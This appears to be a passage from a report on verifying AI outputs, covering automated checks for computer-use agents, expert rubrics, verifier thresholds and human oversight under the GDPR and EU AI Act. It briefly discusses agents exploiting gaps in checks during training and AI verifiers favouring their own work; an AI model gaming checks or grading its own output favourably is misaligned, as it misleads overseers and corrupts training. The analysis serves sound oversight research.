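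The developers could also require the words to stay the same, which would rule out this trick, but they would have to think of it first. They can look for such gaps by running the check on deliberately wrong results, including an empty file, a damaged one and one that is correct only in the part the check covers. This is like giving seeded errors to a human verifier, except that the check will normally give the same verdict each time on the same input.

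### How often automatic checks are wrong

Lv and colleagues needed thousands of tasks, so they had models write the checks as well. One model proposed a task and a checking program, another reviewed the logic, and a third tried the task on a live system. Of the programs, 94.5% ran properly, but even those can give the wrong verdict.

To find out how often this happened, experts examined 10 attempts from each of 16 kinds of application and decided whether the agent had succeeded. They agreed with the automatic check on 132 of the 160 attempts, or 82.5%.

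| Experts' verdict | Check passed the attempt | Check failed the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success (117 attempts) | 100 | 17 |
| Failure (43 attempts) | 11 | 32 |

False alarms outnumbered false acceptances only because most attempts were successful. The false alarm rate was about 15% (17 of 117 successful attempts). The catch rate was about 74% (32 of 43 failed attempts), so roughly one failed attempt in four would have earned a reward. With only 43 failures, the true share of failed attempts rewarded could plausibly be from 15% to 40%.

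The errors were also uneven across tasks. In tasks involving operating-system settings, the experts judged all ten attempts successful, but the checks marked four of them as failures. The reward can therefore be much less reliable on some kinds of task than the overall figure of 82.5% suggests.

Even so, training on the imperfect rewards helped the agents. The best one went from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld, a separate benchmark of desktop tasks, although OSWorld also scores agents automatically. The audit covered a single sample of attempts, so it can't show whether the agents exploited the checks more as training went on. A project could test for this by repeating the audit at several stages of training. If the automatic pass rate rises while the experts' pass rate stays the same, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checks instead of doing the tasks.

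### Turning expert judgment into a rubric

No simple program can decide whether a chatbot's answer about a political dispute is fair. Experts can write down criteria for fairness, however, and an AI verifier can apply them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this for answers about the news:

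1. Senior experts judge the same answers and explain their reasoning in interviews.
2. A small team turns the reasons that recur into written standards and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently.
3. A second group of experts labels a set of answers independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the AI verifier until it reproduces those labels as closely as possible.
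5. They test it on answers that they had set aside.

The standards specify, for example, that writing an argument for one side of an issue counts as neutral when a user asks for it, and that refusing does not. For sources, the AI verifier sorts each citation into one of six types and flags government-controlled outlets.

The experts' agreement with one another had to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The AI verifier's F1 score against the settled labels had to reach 0.70.

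| What they judged | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI verifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a government controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way an answer leans politically | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts fell just short of their own target on political lean. The AI verifier's score there is harder to interpret, because different experts might have produced noticeably different labels.

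Good verdicts on individual citations also didn't produce good scores for whole answers. When Goldfarb and colleagues combined the citation scores into one score per answer, those scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. One possible reason is that many answers had similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. A developer who used the combined scores to choose the better-sourced of two answers would often choose wrongly.

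Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own source-quality rubrics. One rubric's agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.03), and the other's reached 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided verifier. But the agents had only a brief description of the task and no expert labels, and the test defined bad sources by the experts' own categories. The comparison shows that a model won't reliably reproduce rules it hasn't been given, but not that months of interviews are the only way to supply them.

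### Criteria that change during grading

People rarely know all their criteria in advance. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in 2024. Suppose a doctor decides that a summary of a drug's leaflet must mention every side effect. The first summary lists sixty, and the doctor realises patients need only the serious ones. The doctor then has to change the rubric and regrade any summaries marked under the old rule.

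Forum AI expects some of this. Its experts discuss real AI answers from the start, and persistent disagreement among them leads to revised standards. Once the labelling rules are final, though, engineers may change only the AI verifier, which prevents them from quietly redefining neutrality as whatever the verifier can detect. But newer models may produce a kind of bias that the experts never saw and the fixed rubric doesn't cover. People therefore need to keep reading some new outputs without the rubric, and revise the rubric when they find a fault it doesn't cover.

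### Is an F1 score of 0.70 good enough?

Goldfarb and colleagues justify the 0.70 threshold only by saying that it indicates moderate agreement for most everyday tasks, but an AI verifier can reach it without being useful.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are acceptable and an AI verifier accepts all 100. For acceptable answers, its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. For unacceptable answers, its F1 score is 0. The average, weighted by the number of answers of each kind, is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71. The verifier therefore passes the threshold without catching any of the unacceptable answers.

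An unweighted average would be 0.44, which would reveal the problem. Goldfarb and colleagues report both averages, and their neutrality verifier scores at least 0.85 on each, so it isn't accepting everything. The fault is in the threshold, which another project might adopt without looking at the details.

Even when good and bad answers are equally common, a score of 0.70 allows many mistakes. Given 50 bad answers and 50 good ones, an AI verifier with 70% precision and recall would miss 15 bad answers and flag 15 good ones. That may be acceptable for comparing two models' average scores over thousands of answers, if the mistakes affect both models equally, but such a verifier would be a poor way to decide which medical answers patients see.

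A better approach is to decide first how many bad outputs the project can tolerate and how many good ones it can lose. Those limits set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false alarm rate for the AI verifier, whose actual rates the project can measure against expert labels. It should measure them separately for each serious kind of error, since the verifier can have a good average and still never catch one kind.

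### Models that prefer their own work

Testing an AI verifier only on AI outputs can hide a bias towards them. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. It grades the results with rubrics, to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. In October, Hong and colleagues had reported that the leaders at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A model can satisfy most of a rubric and still produce work that nobody would use, such as a report that covers every topic but misses the main finding.

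The models also ranked their own output above better human work. If one of them had graded the work instead of people, AI could have looked closer to replacing the staff than it was. Training on such judgments would reward a model for work that resembles what it already produces.

A different model might judge more fairly, but models can share preferences, so a project would still have to test for this bias. Experts could rank a mix of human and AI work without knowing the source, and the AI verifier could then rank the same mix. If the verifier consistently ranks AI work higher than the experts do, its scores are biased. Forum AI's published tests compare verdicts only on AI answers, so they could not reveal a preference for AI over human work. The tests of SAM 3's AI verifiers, which measured agreement with people on labels for pictures, could not reveal one either.

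### One mistake in every verdict

A specification saves the most work when many outputs share it. Suppose a team has 10,000 small date-handling programs to check. Reading them all at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, while writing a set of tests and checking it carefully might take 40.

Suppose 500 of the programs go wrong on 29 February. If human verifiers catch 44% of these faults, they will find about 220. A set of tests will find all 500 if it includes that date and none if it doesn't. If the tests' author has a 44% chance of thinking of the date, the tests will also find 220 on average.

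This matters especially in training, because human verifiers who catch 44% of the faults still provide some signal against them, while tests that leave out the date provide none.

A second person can reduce the risk by writing tests without seeing the first set, since two people are less likely to forget the same date. Reading a random sample of the programs that passed also helps, because a person may notice a problem that no test covers. If 5% of the programs have the fault and readers recognise it 44% of the time, a sample of 135 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading them at six minutes each adds 13.5 hours to the 40.

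Once someone finds the fault, the team can add 29 February to the tests and rerun all 10,000 programs in minutes. Verifiers who had read the programs one by one would have to reread every program they had passed. But new tests can't undo the harm from programs already in use, or from a model already trained on the old test results.

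## Who is responsible for a human check

A human check can satisfy a rule without providing much scrutiny. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Suppose a benefits office has a model decide 400 claims a day and one employee approve them. Over an eight-hour day, the employee has 72 seconds per claim, which may not be long enough to read the file. The employee's name is still on every decision, including any that wrongly stops a payment. And because a person approved each one, the office can argue that the restriction doesn't apply. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any nominal human involvement is enough under a literal reading of such laws.

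### Responsibility without authority

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the cognitive engineer David Woods described the employee's position. He imagined a computer program that asks its user for data and then recommends a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the program, but in practice can only accept or reject its recommendation. Woods called this a responsibility–authority double bind. Some users will reject every recommendation, perhaps by finding reasons to call the program unreliable. Others will accept every recommendation, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

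Fear of blame can lead a verifier to accept an output that they think is wrong. Suppose an employee who checks a model's decisions expects 1 unit of blame for approving a wrong decision, since the model made the same mistake, and 10 units for overruling a correct one. If a decision seems 70% likely to be wrong, the expected blame is 0.7 for approving it and 3 (0.3 × 10) for overruling it. Overruling is safer for the employee only if the decision is more than 91% likely to be wrong (10/11). If the employer swapped the penalties, the threshold would fall to 9%, and the employee would reject many correct decisions.

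*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Feigh, 2026) applies the double bind to generative AI. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech, compares a model to a very fast intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for the consequences. It is harder to know when to stop checking a report than when to stop writing one, because the checker doesn't know whether an error exists or where it might be. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted work must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

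Woods preferred to change the design so that the computer gives people evidence for making their own decision, rather than a solution to accept or reject. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments give this some support, because people did better when they saw only quotations than when they also saw the AI's reasoning and label.

### When the overseer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

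In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Two months later, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the car was driving itself. The driver may have been looking at a screen for monitoring the car, although police said the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

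Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention during long periods when the car drove itself, and had turned off a feature that could have made up for a lapse. The driver may well have been careless, but punishing the driver doesn't change either decision, and a replacement would have the same difficult job.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that the machine's display showed that it hadn't delivered the dose, so operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. A person who approves an AI-written report is easier to blame, because the mistake was on the page in front of them. It may look obvious once pointed out, even if it was hard to find among hundreds of correct statements.

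### The case against requiring oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

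The second flaw is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems seem safe enough to use. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed the people using it, and so did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a perfect verifier would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Because the chief and the companies had chosen to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

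Green also criticises a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court that let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual circumstances. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, first from laboratory tests with members of the public and then from tests with the officials who would do the job. The public would review and approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring the human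 checks afterwards. Monitoring is important because laboratory tests can overstate the share of errors people catch if they contain more errors than ordinary work.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a person with real authority can catch unusual cases and gives the people affected someone to appeal to. Suppose a model stops a claimant's benefits because their income doubled in one month, but the increase was a one-time payment of back wages. A caseworker who reads the employer's letter can restore the benefits. Green partly accepts this reply, agreeing that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors.

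But an appeal comes after the harm, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to make one. Reviewing an appeal also differs from routine approval, because the claimant identifies the mistake and may bring evidence of it, while the employee approving 400 claims has to find the mistakes unaided. The reply is a good reason to give people discretion and a right to appeal, but it doesn't show that routine approval catches many errors.

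### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Companies that provide these systems must enable the people overseeing them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
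- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop

The power to override addresses part of Woods's double bind, though people may still be afraid to use it. The duty on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not help much. The physicians in Pakistan who took a 20-hour course on AI were still less accurate when some of the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each person has to review.

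The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a minimum time for each decision.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by matching a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so a case like the Detroit arrest might not be covered. A second person also adds less protection if the software has picked out a lookalike similar enough to fool both people. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to record at least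 the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but it doesn't require a record of how they verified it.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
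| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the relevant date above | By 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amending law also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is good enough.

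The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### Showing that a check is real

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is supposed to check the outputs, but an auditor also needs evidence of how they do it.

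| Evidence | Warning sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | People approve files faster than anyone could read them | Whether people who take longer notice more |
| Authority to reject | Managers routinely reverse rejections or penalise the delays they cause | Whether the verifier knows when to reject |
| Rejection rate and catch rate together | The verifier rejects some outputs but misses most seeded errors | Whether natural errors are harder to spot |
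| Training | The organisation records attendance but never tests performance | Whether the skills last in daily work |
| Records of what the verifier inspected | The record contains only a name and "approved" | Whether the verifier judged the evidence correctly |

The rejection rate is easy to misread by itself. Suppose two offices each check 1,000 decisions, and each rejects 20.

| | Office A | Office B |
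|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the model | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 18 | 11 |
| Correct decisions rejected | 2 | 9 |
| Total rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 2 | 89 |

Office A and Office B both have a rejection rate of 2%. Office A has a good model and an attentive verifier, while Office B has a worse model and a verifier who misses 89% of the model's errors. If each office planted 50 similar errors, Office A's verifier would catch about 45 and Office B's would catch five or six.

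Demanding more rejections wouldn't solve the problem. Green describes British and European guidance that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This could catch an employee who approves everything, but an office could get around it by rejecting outputs at random. A verifier who rejects a random 10% catches 10% of the errors and discards 10% of the correct outputs, so the error rate among accepted outputs stays the same. The rule could also penalise Office A, which has few errors to reject.

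A quota for rejections changes only how much evidence people demand before rejecting an answer. Woods distinguished this threshold from people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Good records also help assign responsibility after a mistake. If the benefits office's log contains only the employee's name, the employee is the obvious person to blame. If it also shows that the office assigned the employee 400 claims that day and that the employee never had time to open the file, an investigator can hold the manager who set the workload responsible. Managers have little reason to keep records that could be used against them, so a law that requires a human check should also require a record of the conditions under which people do it.
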